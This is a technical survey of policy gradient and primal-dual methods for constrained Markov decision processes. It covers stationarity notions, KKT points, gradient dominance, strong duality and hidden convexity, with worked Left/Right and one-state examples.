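# Stationary points and convergence of policy gradient methods in constrained reinforcement learning

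## Constrained problems, policy gradients and what "stationary" means

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks actions based on the current state, to do well on one objective while keeping one or more expected costs under set limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that should deliver the highest bitrate it can within an energy budget. Problems of the same form arise in robotics, autonomous driving and financial management.

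Training usually follows gradients. The learner estimates how small changes to the policy would alter the objective and the constrained costs, takes a small step that improves a weighted combination of them, and repeats. It can settle only at a policy where the gradients balance. The method therefore works only if the iterates reach such a policy and that policy is good. Neither is obvious, because the functions are not convex and the weights change during training. Without convexity, a policy that no small change improves need not be the best one. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that most earlier guarantees for gradient methods on constrained problems either held only in the limit of infinitely many steps or led only to a locally balanced policy, which might be poor.

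### Costs, limits and policies

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has finitely many states and actions, a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a distribution ρ over starting states, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later costs count for less. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. There are m + 1 cost functions, c_0 to c_m, and each has an expected discounted total:

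J_i(π) = E[ c_i(s_0, a_0) + γ c_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² c_i(s_2, a_2) + … ]

The expectation is over starting states, actions and transitions. The task is to minimise J_0(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ b_i for each i from 1 to m. Much of the literature instead maximises a reward and requires a "utility" to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent after a change of sign. The transition table is fixed, though the learner may not know it.

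*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works through a CMDP small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, Left and Right. In Left, the action "left" keeps the agent there, and both the objective cost and the constraint cost are zero. The action "right" moves the agent to Right, with an objective cost of −1 and a constraint cost of +1. The agent then stays in Right whatever it does, and both costs are −1 at every step. The limit on the constraint cost is b_1 = 0. Leaving Left therefore lowers the objective cost but at first raises the constraint cost.

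The only real choice is p, the probability of playing "left" in Left. Write q for the probability that an episode begins in Left. With γ = 1/4 the totals, in cost form, are

J_0 = −(4/3)[q·u(p) + (1 − q)] and J_1 = (2/3)q·u(p) − (4/3)(1 − q), where u(p) = (1 − p)/(1 − p/4).

The quantity u(p) falls from 1 for an agent that always leaves to 0 for one that always stays.

When q = 7/9, an agent that always plays "right" gets J_0 ≈ −1.33, the lowest objective value available, but exceeds the constraint limit with J_1 ≈ 0.22. An agent that always plays "left" stays well within the limit (J_1 ≈ −0.30) but gets only J_0 ≈ −0.30. The only optimum is the random policy with p = 1/2, which gives J_0 ≈ −0.89 and meets the limit exactly, and no deterministic policy comes near it.

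An ordinary MDP, without constraints, always has a deterministic optimal policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) also cites a classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that a single policy can be optimal for all starting states. This second property fails in the Left/Right problem too. For q between 2/3 and 1, the optimal p is 2(3q − 2)/(3q − 1), which is 0 at q = 2/3, 1/2 at q = 7/9, about 0.82 at q = 0.9 and 1 at q = 1.

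A CMDP limits the average constraint cost over starting states and chance, so episodes that begin in Right, each with a constraint cost of −4/3, offset some departures from Left in other episodes. The fewer episodes begin in Right, the more often the agent must stay in Left. This is a safety concern because a policy can satisfy the limit on average while exceeding it in most episodes. At the optimum for q = 7/9, an episode that begins in Left has an expected constraint cost of about 0.38, well above the limit of zero.

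### The policy gradient

The simplest way to put gradients to work is to treat the action probabilities π(a | s) themselves as the parameters. The literature calls this direct parameterization. The derivative of an expected cost with respect to one of these probabilities then has a short formula, the policy gradient theorem:

∂J_i / ∂π(a | s) = (1/(1 − γ)) · d(s) · Q_i(s, a)

Here d(s) is the discounted fraction of time that the policy spends in state s, and Q_i(s, a) is the expected cost of type i from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues state the formula for rewards, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states it for costs. Because the gradient contains the factor d(s), it is zero in any state the policy never reaches, and a gradient method won't change the policy's actions there,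 however bad they are. Many theorems therefore assume coverage, meaning that the initial distribution gives every state positive probability.

The parameters must also remain probabilities, so they must be non-negative and sum to one in each state. A policy is stationary if no permitted move lowers the cost to first order, so its gradient need not be zero. Agarwal and colleagues measure this by the largest first-order improvement from moving towards any other policy, which in cost form is the maximum over π′ of the sum of (π(a | s) − π′(a | s)) · ∂J/∂π(a | s). Kitamura and colleagues call the same quantity a Frank–Wolfe gap. It is zero exactly at stationary points. In the Left/Right problem with the limit ignored, p = 0 is stationary for J_0 even though the slope there is about 0.78, because increasing p raises the cost to first order and p cannot go below zero.

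Direct parameterization can represent every policy whose probabilities depend only on the current state. So can the softmax parameterization, which turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. A neural network with fewer parameters than state-action pairs generally cannot represent all of these policies, and a result for direct parameterization does not carry over to such a network without further argument.

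### Curved in the policy, straight in the occupancy measure

The definition of J_i does not guarantee that it is convex in π. In the Left/Right problem, the curvature comes from repeated steps, since an agent that starts in Left is still there after t steps with probability p^t. The costs are linear in p when γ = 0, because only the first action counts, but they are curved when γ = 1/4, because later actions count too.

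For episodes that begin in Left, the constraint cost is 0.67 at p = 0 and 0 at p = 1. At p = 1/2 it is 0.38, which is above the average of those two values, 0.33. A convex function never lies above its chord, so J_1 is not convex. J_0 curves the other way and is convex in this problem, but the objective is not always convex. Agarwal and colleagues give a small MDP where it is non-convex under both direct and softmax parameterization. Ding and colleagues add, in the natural policy gradient paper, that the set of permitted parameters can also be non-convex, so two parameter settings can each respect a limit while a setting on the straight line between them breaks it.

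A change of variables removes the curvature. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [the sum over t of γ^t × the probability of being in s and taking a at time t]

Every expected cost is then a weighted sum, J_i = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s, a) c_i(s, a), and so linear in d. A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the Bellman flow equations, which require that the frequency of being in each state s′ equal the frequency of arriving there:

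Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

These equations are also linear, so minimising J_0 under the limits is a linear program. Dividing d(s, a) by its sum over actions in state s recovers the policy wherever that sum is positive.

The Left/Right example shows the difference between averaging occupancy measures and averaging action probabilities. For an episode that begins in Left, the occupancy measure lists the frequencies of playing "left" in Left, playing "right" in Left, and being in Right. It is (0, 3/4, 1/4) for always leaving and (1, 0, 0) for always staying. The average of the two is (1/2, 3/8, 1/8), and because the constraint cost is linear in these frequencies, its cost is exactly the average of the two policies' costs, 0.33. The policy with those frequencies is p = 4/7. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives p = 1/2, whose cost is not the average.

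The linear program also explains why the optimal policy may be randomised. The corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies, and without constraints some corner is always optimal. A constraint that cuts through the set creates new corners between the old ones, where the policy has to randomise between actions.

Solving the problem as a linear program requires the transition table and one variable for every state-action pair. Ding and colleagues point out that searching over policies directly can handle large state spaces by using parameterized policies such as neural networks, and that simulated episodes are enough to estimate the gradients. The linear program is still useful for proofs and for computing the true optimum of a small test problem.

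### The Lagrangian and the primal-dual loop

The usual way to bring limits into a gradient method is to charge for exceeding them. The Lagrangian does this with a non-negative weight λ_i, or multiplier, for each limit:

L_λ(π) = J_0(π) + Σ λ_i (J_i(π) − b_i)

For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is, apart from a constant, the expected cost of an ordinary MDP whose cost function is c_0 + Σ λ_i c_i. Its gradient is the same weighted sum of the gradients of the individual expected costs.

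Slater's condition assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin ξ > 0. Strong duality then holds, meaning that the best value of the constrained problem equals the value obtained by minimising L_λ over policies and then choosing the multipliers that make this minimum as large as possible. This is true even though the problem is non-convex in π, because it can be written as a linear program. Slater's condition also bounds the best multiplier. With a single limit, the multiplier is at most the gap in J_0 between the policy with the margin and the optimum, divided by ξ. In the Left/Right problem with q = 7/9, the always-left policy has a margin of 8/27 and an objective gap of 16/27, so the bound is 2, which is also the exact value of the best multiplier.

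Strong duality says that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, and it is easy to infer more from it than that. The table below gives the costs of three policies for q = 7/9 and their Lagrangians at three multipliers, all computed from the formulas above.

| Policy in Left | J_0 | J_1 (limit 0) | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 2 | L at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (p = 0) | −1.33 | 0.22 | −1.11 | −0.89 | −0.67 |
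| Half and half (p = 1/2) | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Always left (p = 1) | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.59 | −0.89 | −1.19 |

When λ is below 2, the policy that breaks the limit minimises the Lagrangian, and when λ is above 2, the policy that leaves budget unused does. At λ = 2 every p minimises it, so no fixed multiplier, even the best one, singles out the right policy. Ding and colleagues discuss this problem as the "scalarization fallacy". For a fixed λ, a standard solver also typically returns a deterministic policy, and both deterministic policies are wrong here.

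Primal-dual methods respond by moving the multipliers during training. The basic loop repeats two updates, in which Proj stands for the nearest permitted point:

π ← Proj(π − η_1 ∇L_λ(π))

λ_i ← Proj(λ_i + η_2 (J_i(π) − b_i))

The policy takes a descent step on the current Lagrangian. Each multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the corresponding limit and falls, but never below zero, while the policy is below that limit. The constants η_1 and η_2 are step sizes. Ding and colleagues trace this version to Abad and Krishnamurthy (2003). Most theory and practice build on this loop, but there are also purely dual and purely primal methods. A purely dual method solves an entire unconstrained learning problem before each change of λ, which takes a lot of computation. A purely primal method uses no multipliers and switches between lowering J_0 and lowering whichever cost is over its limit.

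### Gradient conflict

The objective and a constrained cost are in gradient conflict at a policy when the directions that lower them have a negative inner product. A small step along the negative gradient of one then increases the other, to first order. Under direct parameterization, the comparison should use only the part of each gradient that keeps the probabilities in every state summing to one, because adding a constant to a cost function changes the rest of the gradient without changing the problem.

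In the Left/Right problem with discount factor γ = 1/4, the two costs conflict at every p because leaving Left lowers J_0 but raises J_1. When γ is above 1/2, the later benefits of being in Right outweigh the initial cost, so leaving lowers both J_0 and J_1 and the conflict disappears.

Gradients can conflict even at an optimal policy, so conflict does not mean that training has gone wrong. If an optimal policy gives every action positive probability and the limits prevent a lower J_0, balance requires the gradient of J_0 to cancel against the weighted sum of the other gradients. At least one limited cost must then conflict with the objective at the optimum. Any harm comes from how an algorithm handles conflicting gradients before it reaches the optimum.

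### Four things called stationary

In the older MDP literature, a "stationary policy" is one that does not change with time, a meaning unrelated to gradients. Even within optimisation, authors use "stationary" in at least four different senses.

In the weakest sense, a policy is stationary for L_λ at a fixed λ, meaning that no permitted small change lowers that weighted sum to first order. Such a policy may break every limit. In the Left/Right problem, p = 0 is stationary in this sense at λ = 1, and every policy is at λ = 2. Proofs of optimality in one fixed environment start with this kind of stationarity, because L_λ is then the cost of an ordinary MDP and gradient dominance, the property that every stationary point is optimal, can apply to it. At this stage, the proofs establish only that the policy minimises L_λ, and the table shows how far such a policy can be from a solution of the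 constrained problem.

A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is a policy and a set of multipliers such that the policy respects every limit and is stationary for L_λ, and every limit it meets with room to spare has multiplier zero. The Left/Right problem with q = 7/9 has exactly one KKT point, p = 1/2 with λ = 2. Proofs that stationary points solve the constrained problem are essentially about KKT points, as are counterexamples to such claims in one fixed environment.

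A fixed point of the joint policy-multiplier dynamics is a policy-multiplier pair that an algorithm's updates leave unchanged, so it depends on the algorithm. For the basic loop with unbounded multipliers, the fixed points are exactly the KKT points, but small changes to the loop break this match. Many implementations and proofs cap the multiplier. If the cap in the Left/Right problem is 1, the loop can settle at p = 0 and λ = 1, where the policy is over its limit and the multiplier cannot rise. Regularisation, which adds terms to make the problem better behaved, also moves the fixed point. The regularised method of Ding and colleagues moves towards a saddle point (a pair in which neither the policy nor the multipliers can do better by changing alone) of an altered Lagrangian, which is close to the original Lagrangian when the added terms are small.

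A fixed point can exist without training converging to it. If the basic loop starts near p = 1/2 and λ = 2, with the multiplier slightly too high, the policy moves towards "left", the constraint cost drops below its limit, and the multiplier starts to fall. When the multiplier reaches 2, the constraint cost is still below its limit, so the multiplier keeps falling and the policy turns back. Linearising the two updates around the fixed point shows that, with constant step sizes and simultaneous updates, each cycle ends slightly farther from the fixed point than the last. Convergence theorems for the final policy concern this joint motion of the policy and multiplier, and most of the technical work in proving them goes into controlling it.

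The fourth usage comes from robust problems, where a policy is evaluated by its worst case over a set of possible environments. A maximum over environments has kinks wherever two of them tie for worst, and there is no single gradient at a kink. Kitamura and colleagues instead use subgradients, which for this objective are the weighted averages of the tied environments' gradients. They call a policy stationary when zero is a subgradient of the objective combined with the constraint that the policy's probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one. The size of the gradient is still a poor measure of progress. For example, the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, so it doesn't shrink as x approaches the minimum.

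The remedy is the Moreau envelope. Its value at a policy π is the minimum, over all policies π′, of the worst-case cost of π′ plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between π′ and π. With a strong enough penalty, this function is smooth, and a small gradient at π means that π is close to a policy that is nearly stationary for the original objective. This is usually what "near-stationary" means in this literature. The counterexamples for uncertain environments, and the theorems that restore convergence there, depend on whether a near-stationary policy must be nearly optimal.

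Some evidence does not concern any of the four. Convergence theorems for averaged policies bound the average cost over a whole training run, and a run that circles the optimum forever can satisfy that bound. Hardness proofs limit what any efficient algorithm can achieve, whether or not it follows gradients. Experiments on small problems can compare the trained policy with the optimum from the linear program, which is a more direct test than any check of stationarity. With neural networks, the optimum is usually unknown and only training curves are available. A flat curve can mean that training has reached a KKT point, or that the multiplier has hit its cap and the policy is stuck violating a constraint. Distinguishing the two requires plotting the constraint costs as well.

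## Proofs that stationary points are optimal in one fixed environment

Every KKT point is optimal in a CMDP with a single transition table, a full policy class and a starting distribution that covers every state, even though the KKT conditions involve only first derivatives at one policy. One proof combines a known property of ordinary MDPs with a few lines of algebra. Another uses the occupancy measure and also covers objectives that are not sums of per-step costs.

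### Gradient dominance in an ordinary MDP

Take an ordinary MDP with expected cost J and lowest achievable cost J*. Write G(π) for the Frank–Wolfe gap, the largest first-order improvement available by moving from π towards another policy. If the starting distribution ρ gives every state positive probability, then every policy satisfies

J(π) − J* ≤ D · G(π), with D = 1/((1 − γ) min_s ρ(s)).

A stationary policy has G(π) = 0, so it is optimal. Agarwal and colleagues proved a slightly sharper version for rewards in 2019 and pointed to forerunners by Kakade and Langford (2002) and by Scherrer and Geist (2014). Kitamura and colleagues restate the result for a single environment, with the constant above, in a 2026 paper that refutes several attempts to extend it to uncertain environments.

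The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies using the values of only one of them. Let V(s) be the expected cost from state s under π. Then V(s) − Q(s, a) is the saving from taking action a once and returning to π afterwards. For any other policy π′ with state frequencies d′,

J(π) − J(π′) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

To see why, suppose an agent follows π′ for t steps and π from then on. At t = 0 its cost is J(π), and as t grows its cost approaches J(π′). Raising t by one changes a single action and lowers the cost by γ^t times the average of V − Q over the states that π′ reaches at time t. Adding up these reductions over all t gives the formula.

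Now let π′ be an optimal policy π* with state frequencies d*. Gradient dominance follows in four steps.

1. In each state, replace the average saving under π* by the largest saving from any single action, g(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a). This is never negative, because V(s) is an average of the Q(s, a). So J(π) − J* is at most (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d*(s) g(s).
2. Replace the frequencies d* by the frequencies d of the current policy. Because g(s) ≥ 0, this costs at most a factor max_s d*(s)/d(s).
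3. The remaining sum, (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s) g(s), is exactly G(π). The derivative with respect to π(a | s) is d(s)Q(s, a)/(1 − γ), and the best first-order move puts all probability on the cheapest action in every state.
4. The ratio in step 2 is at most D, since d*(s) ≤ 1 and d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)ρ(s). The second inequality holds because the first time step alone contributes (1 − γ)ρ(s) to d(s).

In the Left/Right problem with γ = 1/4 and q = 7/9, the rarer starting state has probability 2/9, so D = 1/(3/4 × 2/9) = 6. We first ignore the limit and consider p = 1/2. Its objective cost is −0.89 and the best possible is −1.33, a distance of 0.44. Its Frank–Wolfe gap is 0.51, so the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 3.05, a correct but loose bound. Most of the slack comes from step 4. The frequency ratio d*/d is 7/8 in Left and 5/4 in Right. The agent's actions make no difference in Right, so only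 the Left ratio matters, and using 7/8 in place of D gives the exact distance of 0.44.

Dominance turns any theorem about reaching stationary points into one about reaching optimal policies. Agarwal and colleagues use it to show that projected gradient steps of size (1 − γ)³/(2γ|A|) produce a policy within ε of the optimum after about

64γ|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) × (max_s d*(s)/ρ(s))²

steps, where |S| and |A| count the states and actions. The guarantee is for the best policy found along the way. For the Left/Right objective and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 126,000 steps. Calculating the steps by hand shows that the same step size takes the agent from p = 1 to the exact optimum, p = 0, in five.

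With |S| states, the smallest starting probability is at most 1/|S|, so D is at least |S|/(1 − γ). For a million states and γ = 0.99, D is at least 10⁸, and guaranteeing that a policy is within 0.1 of optimal would require a Frank–Wolfe gap of at most 10⁻⁹. The theorem still rules out suboptimal stationary points at that size, but a small measured gradient guarantees little about how close the policy is to optimal.

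### Adding the limits

At fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian L_λ is, up to an additive constant, the expected cost of one ordinary MDP, so gradient dominance applies to it. The gradient dominance constant D does not depend on the costs, so it is the same for every choice of multipliers. A policy at which the weighted gradients of the objective and the constraint costs balance is therefore a global minimizer of L_λ, however strongly the objective and constraints conflict.

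It would be a mistake to conclude this merely from the fact that J_0 and J_1 each have the dominance property. On an interval, take two functions that each dip to a single minimum, at well-separated places. Neither has a spurious stationary point, but their sum can have two dips, one deeper than the other. CMDPs avoid this because the agent visits states with the same frequencies whichever cost one is counting. The gradient of L_λ is

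∂L_λ/∂π(a | s) = (1/(1 − γ)) d(s) [Q_0(s, a) + Σ λ_i Q_i(s, a)]

and the expression in brackets is the Q-function of the combined cost. If J_0 and J_1 came from different transition tables, each Q would carry its own frequencies and the sum would not be the gradient of any single MDP.

Under coverage, the formula also implies that a policy is stationary for L_λ exactly when every action it uses has the lowest combined Q-value in its state. In the Left/Right problem at λ = 2, the combined cost is 0 for "left" and −1 + 2 = 1 for "right", while being in Right has a combined cost of −3 per step, or −4 in total. The Q-value of "right" is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, the same as that of "left", which is why the optimal policy can randomise between them.

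Suppose now that a policy π̂ with multipliers λ̂ is a KKT point, and let π be any policy that respects the limits. Then

J_0(π̂) = L_λ̂(π̂) ≤ L_λ̂(π) ≤ J_0(π)

The equality follows from complementary slackness. Each product λ̂_i(J_i(π̂) − b_i) is zero because either π̂ meets the limit with equality or the multiplier is zero. Gradient dominance gives the first inequality. The second holds because the multipliers are non-negative and π satisfies every limit, so the added terms cannot be positive. Since π̂ also satisfies the limits, it solves the constrained problem.

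Each condition is needed. At λ = 1, the Left/Right policy p = 0 is stationary but infeasible because it exceeds the constraint limit. At λ = 2, the policy p = 1 is stationary and feasible, but it violates complementary slackness because the multiplier is positive while the constraint is slack.

Algorithms stop near KKT points rather than at them, so an approximate version is more useful. If π̂ has Frank–Wolfe gap G for L_λ̂, the same chain of inequalities gives

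J_0(π̂) − J_0(π*) ≤ D · G + Σ λ̂_i (b_i − J_i(π̂))

where π* now solves the constrained problem. The last sum is the price of unused budget. For p = 1 at λ = 2, the gap is zero and the unused budget is 8/27, so the bound is 16/27, or about 0.59. The policy's true distance from the constrained optimum is also 16/27. A low gradient norm thus certifies little until one has checked the slack in each limit, weighted by its multiplier, and any violation separately.

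### Why a violated limit cannot trap the policy

With one fixed environment and coverage, the gradient of a violated cost cannot vanish if some policy respects the limit, so training cannot stall at a violating policy for that reason. J_1 is the expected cost of an ordinary MDP, so a policy stationary for J_1 minimises J_1. Its J_1 is therefore no higher than that of the policy that respects the limit, which means it respects the limit too.

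The inequality behind this argument also gives a minimum size for the gradient. If one policy exceeds the limit by v and another meets it with margin ξ, the Frank–Wolfe gap of J_1 at the first policy is at least (v + ξ)/D. In the Left/Right problem, always leaving exceeds the limit by 0.22 and always staying meets it with a margin of 0.30, so the gap is guaranteed to be at least 0.09, and it is actually 0.39.

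When several limits are violated, the gradients of the violated costs cannot cancel each other if some policy respects all the limits. Suppose they did cancel, with positive weights w_i. The policy would then minimise Σ w_i (J_i − b_i), summed over the violated limits. This sum is positive at the current policy but zero or negative at any policy that respects all the limits, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning covers a penalty that adds up the squared violations, because its gradient is a positively weighted sum of the gradients of the violated costs.

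This protection no longer holds when the objective is added to the sum with a fixed weight. A policy can be stationary for J_0 plus a penalty and still exceed a limit because the penalty is too weak. Such a policy is a global minimum of the penalized objective but doesn't solve the constrained problem, so the weight has to be changed.

### The linear program and strong duality

The second approach starts from the linear program over occupancy measures. Strong duality follows from this program, and its proof shows what the multipliers measure.

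Let P(b) be the lowest objective cost achievable when the limit on J_1 is b. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, show that P is convex (concave in their reward version). Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits gives the occupancy measure of some single policy, and by linearity each of its costs is the average of the two original policies' costs. This policy therefore satisfies the averaged limit, so P at the averaged limit is no higher than the average of the two values of P.

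A convex function has a supporting line at b. Call its slope −λ*, which cannot be positive because a looser limit never raises the optimal cost. For every policy π,

J_0(π) ≥ P(J_1(π)) ≥ P(b) − λ*(J_1(π) − b)

Rearranging gives L_λ*(π) ≥ P(b), so the minimum of the Lagrangian at λ* is no lower than the constrained optimum. It is also no higher, because the optimal policy stays within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

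For the Left/Right problem with q = 7/9, eliminating p gives P(b) = −8/9 − 2b for limits from −8/27 to 2/9, and P(b) = −4/3 for looser ones. Over the first range the slope is −2, so raising the limit lowers the objective cost by twice as much, and the best multiplier is 2. Every policy minimises the Lagrangian at λ = 2 because all policies lie on the supporting line that contains this straight segment.

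Paternain and colleagues work with continuous states and actions and assume Slater's condition, which ensures that the supporting line is not vertical. Ding and colleagues assume the same condition and cite Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for the finite case. For a finite CMDP, ordinary linear programming duality supplies multipliers even when no policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. If the Left/Right limit is −8/27, only the always-left policy respects it, but λ = 2 and every larger λ still close the duality gap. The practical drawback of losing Slater's condition is therefore that the best multipliers no longer have an upper bound.

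Strong duality requires neither coverage nor gradients, so it explains little about training. It leaves open how to minimise the Lagrangian over policies, which is a non-convex problem. Ding and colleagues criticise the 2019 paper on this point, because its dual descent method assumes an oracle that solves the problem. In a finite CMDP with coverage, gradient dominance justifies replacing the oracle with a policy gradient method.

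### Hidden convexity

The occupancy measure is one example of a change of variables that makes a non-convex problem convex. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, study such problems in general. Their definition requires a cost of the form F(x) = H(c(x)), where H is convex, the map c is invertible, and its values fill a convex set. It also requires a number μ_c > 0 such that

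‖c(x) − c(y)‖ ≥ μ_c ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

In a CMDP, x is the policy and c(x) is its occupancy measure. Computing c would require the transition table, but an algorithm never has to compute it.

The proof that stationary points are global minima is geometric. If x is suboptimal and x* is optimal, the straight line from c(x) to c(x*) lies in the convex space, and mapping it back to the original space gives a curve that starts at x. A fraction α of the way along the line, the cost has fallen, by convexity, by at least α(F(x) − F(x*)), and the point has moved by at most α‖c(x) − c(x*)‖/μ_c. The cost therefore falls at a positive rate as the curve leaves x, so x is not stationary.

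Invertibility without μ_c > 0 does not guarantee that stationary points are optimal. One example is minimizing cos(x) on the interval from δ to 2π − δ, with c(x) = cos(x/2) and H(u) = 2u² − 1. For δ > 0, the only stationary point is the minimum at π. At δ = 0, the map c is still invertible, but μ_c is zero and the maximum at x = 0 is also a stationary point, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. For policies, the counterpart of μ_c > 0 is coverage. Recovering π(a | s) from an occupancy measure requires dividing by the frequency of state s, so when that frequency is close to zero, a tiny change in the occupancy measure can correspond to a large change in the policy.

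Even with μ_c > 0, progress can be very slow. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a hidden-convex function by Jarre that has a single minimum. From a certain starting point, every descent method needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension to lower the function's value by 75%.

What the approach adds for reinforcement learning is convex objectives that are not expected sums of per-step costs. An agent exploring without a reward can maximise the entropy of its occupancy measure. An imitating agent can minimise the divergence between its occupancy measure and an expert's. Gradient dominance for ordinary MDPs already yields the result for a smooth convex H, as follows. Fix a policy π with occupancy measure d, and define a per-step cost c = (1 − γ)∇H(d). By the chain rule, the gradient of H at π equals the policy gradient of this ordinary cost. If π is stationary, it therefore minimises Σ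 ∇H(d)(s, a) d′(s, a) over all occupancy measures d′, and convexity gives

H(d′) ≥ H(d) + Σ ∇H(d)(s, a) (d′(s, a) − d(s, a)) ≥ H(d)

The same constant D also applies here. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use such derivative tables, which they call pseudo-rewards, to estimate gradients for entropy maximisation under a convex constraint. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) also treats these general objectives, as general utilities.

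### Limits that share one change of variables

Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025) extend this theory to constrained problems in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*. They prove that if one map c makes both the objective and the constraint convex, every KKT point at which c is differentiable is a global minimum. Multiplying the first-order condition by the inverse of c's derivative matrix turns it into the first-order condition of the convex problem, where KKT points are always optimal. Conversely, they prove that a global minimum in the relative interior is a KKT point when Slater's condition holds. Their examples include standard CMDPs and CMDPs with convex objectives and constraints, such as exploring as widely as possible while staying close to an expert's occupancy measure.

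The theorem relies mainly on the requirement that a single map make both the objective and the constraint convex. If each becomes convex under its own map, the problem is NP-hard in general. The 2025 paper proves this by encoding integer programming in a problem with variables y and z, a convex objective that rewards z_i = 1, and a constraint that forces z_i = cos(2πy_i). The constraint becomes convex once the cosine is absorbed into a new variable, but z_i = 1 and z_i = cos(2πy_i) together force every y_i to be an integer. The objective and the constraint are each gradient-dominated in this construction, so the problem can be NP-hard even when both functions have that property separately.

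In the paper's two-dimensional example of this failure, the feasible region is a V-shaped strip, and the objective is to minimize the distance to a target point above it. The best feasible point lies on the right arm, about 0.8 from the target. The tip of the left arm is about 1.8 away, but every small feasible move from there increases the distance, so a local search can stop there. A change of variables that straightens the strip makes the objective nonconvex.

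In a CMDP, one occupancy measure determines the objective and all the limits, so the requirement holds for any number of limits. It no longer holds when the objective and the limits may each have a different worst-case environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability lies between a lower and an upper value. The duality gap is zero when the two values are equal, and the paper shows that it can be positive when they differ.

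### The premises

G(π) above uses exact gradients, computed from the true frequencies and Q-values. If sampling leaves an error e in the estimated Frank–Wolfe gap, the bound on the policy's distance from the optimum grows by D · e, which is 10⁸ · e in the million-state problem.

Full coverage is sufficient for dominance but not always necessary. In the Left/Right problem with q = 1, no episode starts in Right, but dominance still holds because the agent has no choice of action there.

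Agarwal and colleagues' version of the theorem allows the gradient to come from a different starting distribution μ than the one used for evaluation, so μ can be chosen to provide coverage artificially. With fixed multipliers, this also holds for L_λ. The KKT derivation then works too, provided the costs in the limits are still measured from the real starting distribution. Measuring everything under μ solves a different problem. For example, a Left/Right agent trained with q = 7/9 learns p = 1/2, and it exceeds its limit by 0.38 if every episode then starts in Left.

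**A full policy class.** Step 3 of the proof compares the policy with one that takes the lowest-cost action in every state, but a restricted class may not contain that second policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if a class can imitate every policy to within ε in each state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the optimal value changes little. This bounds how far the best network falls short of the optimum, but training can still stop at a worse network.

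Softmax policies meet the premise only partly. Their gradient is the direct gradient minus its average in that state, multiplied by π(a | s), so it can be tiny at a bad policy that is nearly deterministic. For the unconstrained Left/Right objective, the softmax gradient at p = 0.999 is about 0.0014, although the objective value is 1.04 away from the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues restore a quantitative guarantee by adding a logarithmic penalty on small probabilities. Wolf and colleagues instead fix one action's parameter at zero in each state and bound the others, which makes the map to occupancy measures invertible with a positive μ_c. Bounds that grow like log(|A|/ε) are enough to approximate every policy to within ε.

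The KKT derivation requires a single set of state frequencies for all the costs, and hidden convexity requires a single map to the occupancy measure. Both exist because the environment has one transition table, which the learner need not know.

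## Counterexamples in one fixed environment

The optimality proofs assume coverage, a full policy class and multipliers that end at the right values. If any of these assumptions fails, gradient training can stop at a poor policy or at one that violates a constraint. Even when they all hold, training can circle the optimum without reaching it. This can happen even in a problem with a single state.

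### Circling the optimum

Suppose an agent makes one decision: it acts with probability p or does nothing. Acting has an objective cost of −1 and a constraint cost of 1, and doing nothing costs nothing, so J_0 = −p and J_1 = p. With a limit of 0.5, the optimal policy is p = 0.5. The Lagrangian is

L_λ(p) = −p + λ(p − 0.5)

and its slope in p is λ − 1. As in the Left/Right problem, the best multiplier does not single out the right policy. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals −0.5 for every p, so every policy is stationary, but only p = 0.5 solves the constrained problem. A method that searches over multipliers alone can therefore find the best one and still return the wrong policy, a weakness that Ding and colleagues point out in dual descent methods.

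With the same step size η for both variables, and with both updates using the old values, the primal-dual loop is

p ← p − η(λ − 1)

λ ← λ + η(p − 0.5)

Write x = p − 0.5 and y = λ − 1 for the distances from the only KKT point. After one step the squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. Every step moves the pair further away until p reaches 0 or 1 and the projection clips it. In the limit of infinitely small steps the equations become dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, which keep x² + y² constant, so the path is a circle around the optimum.

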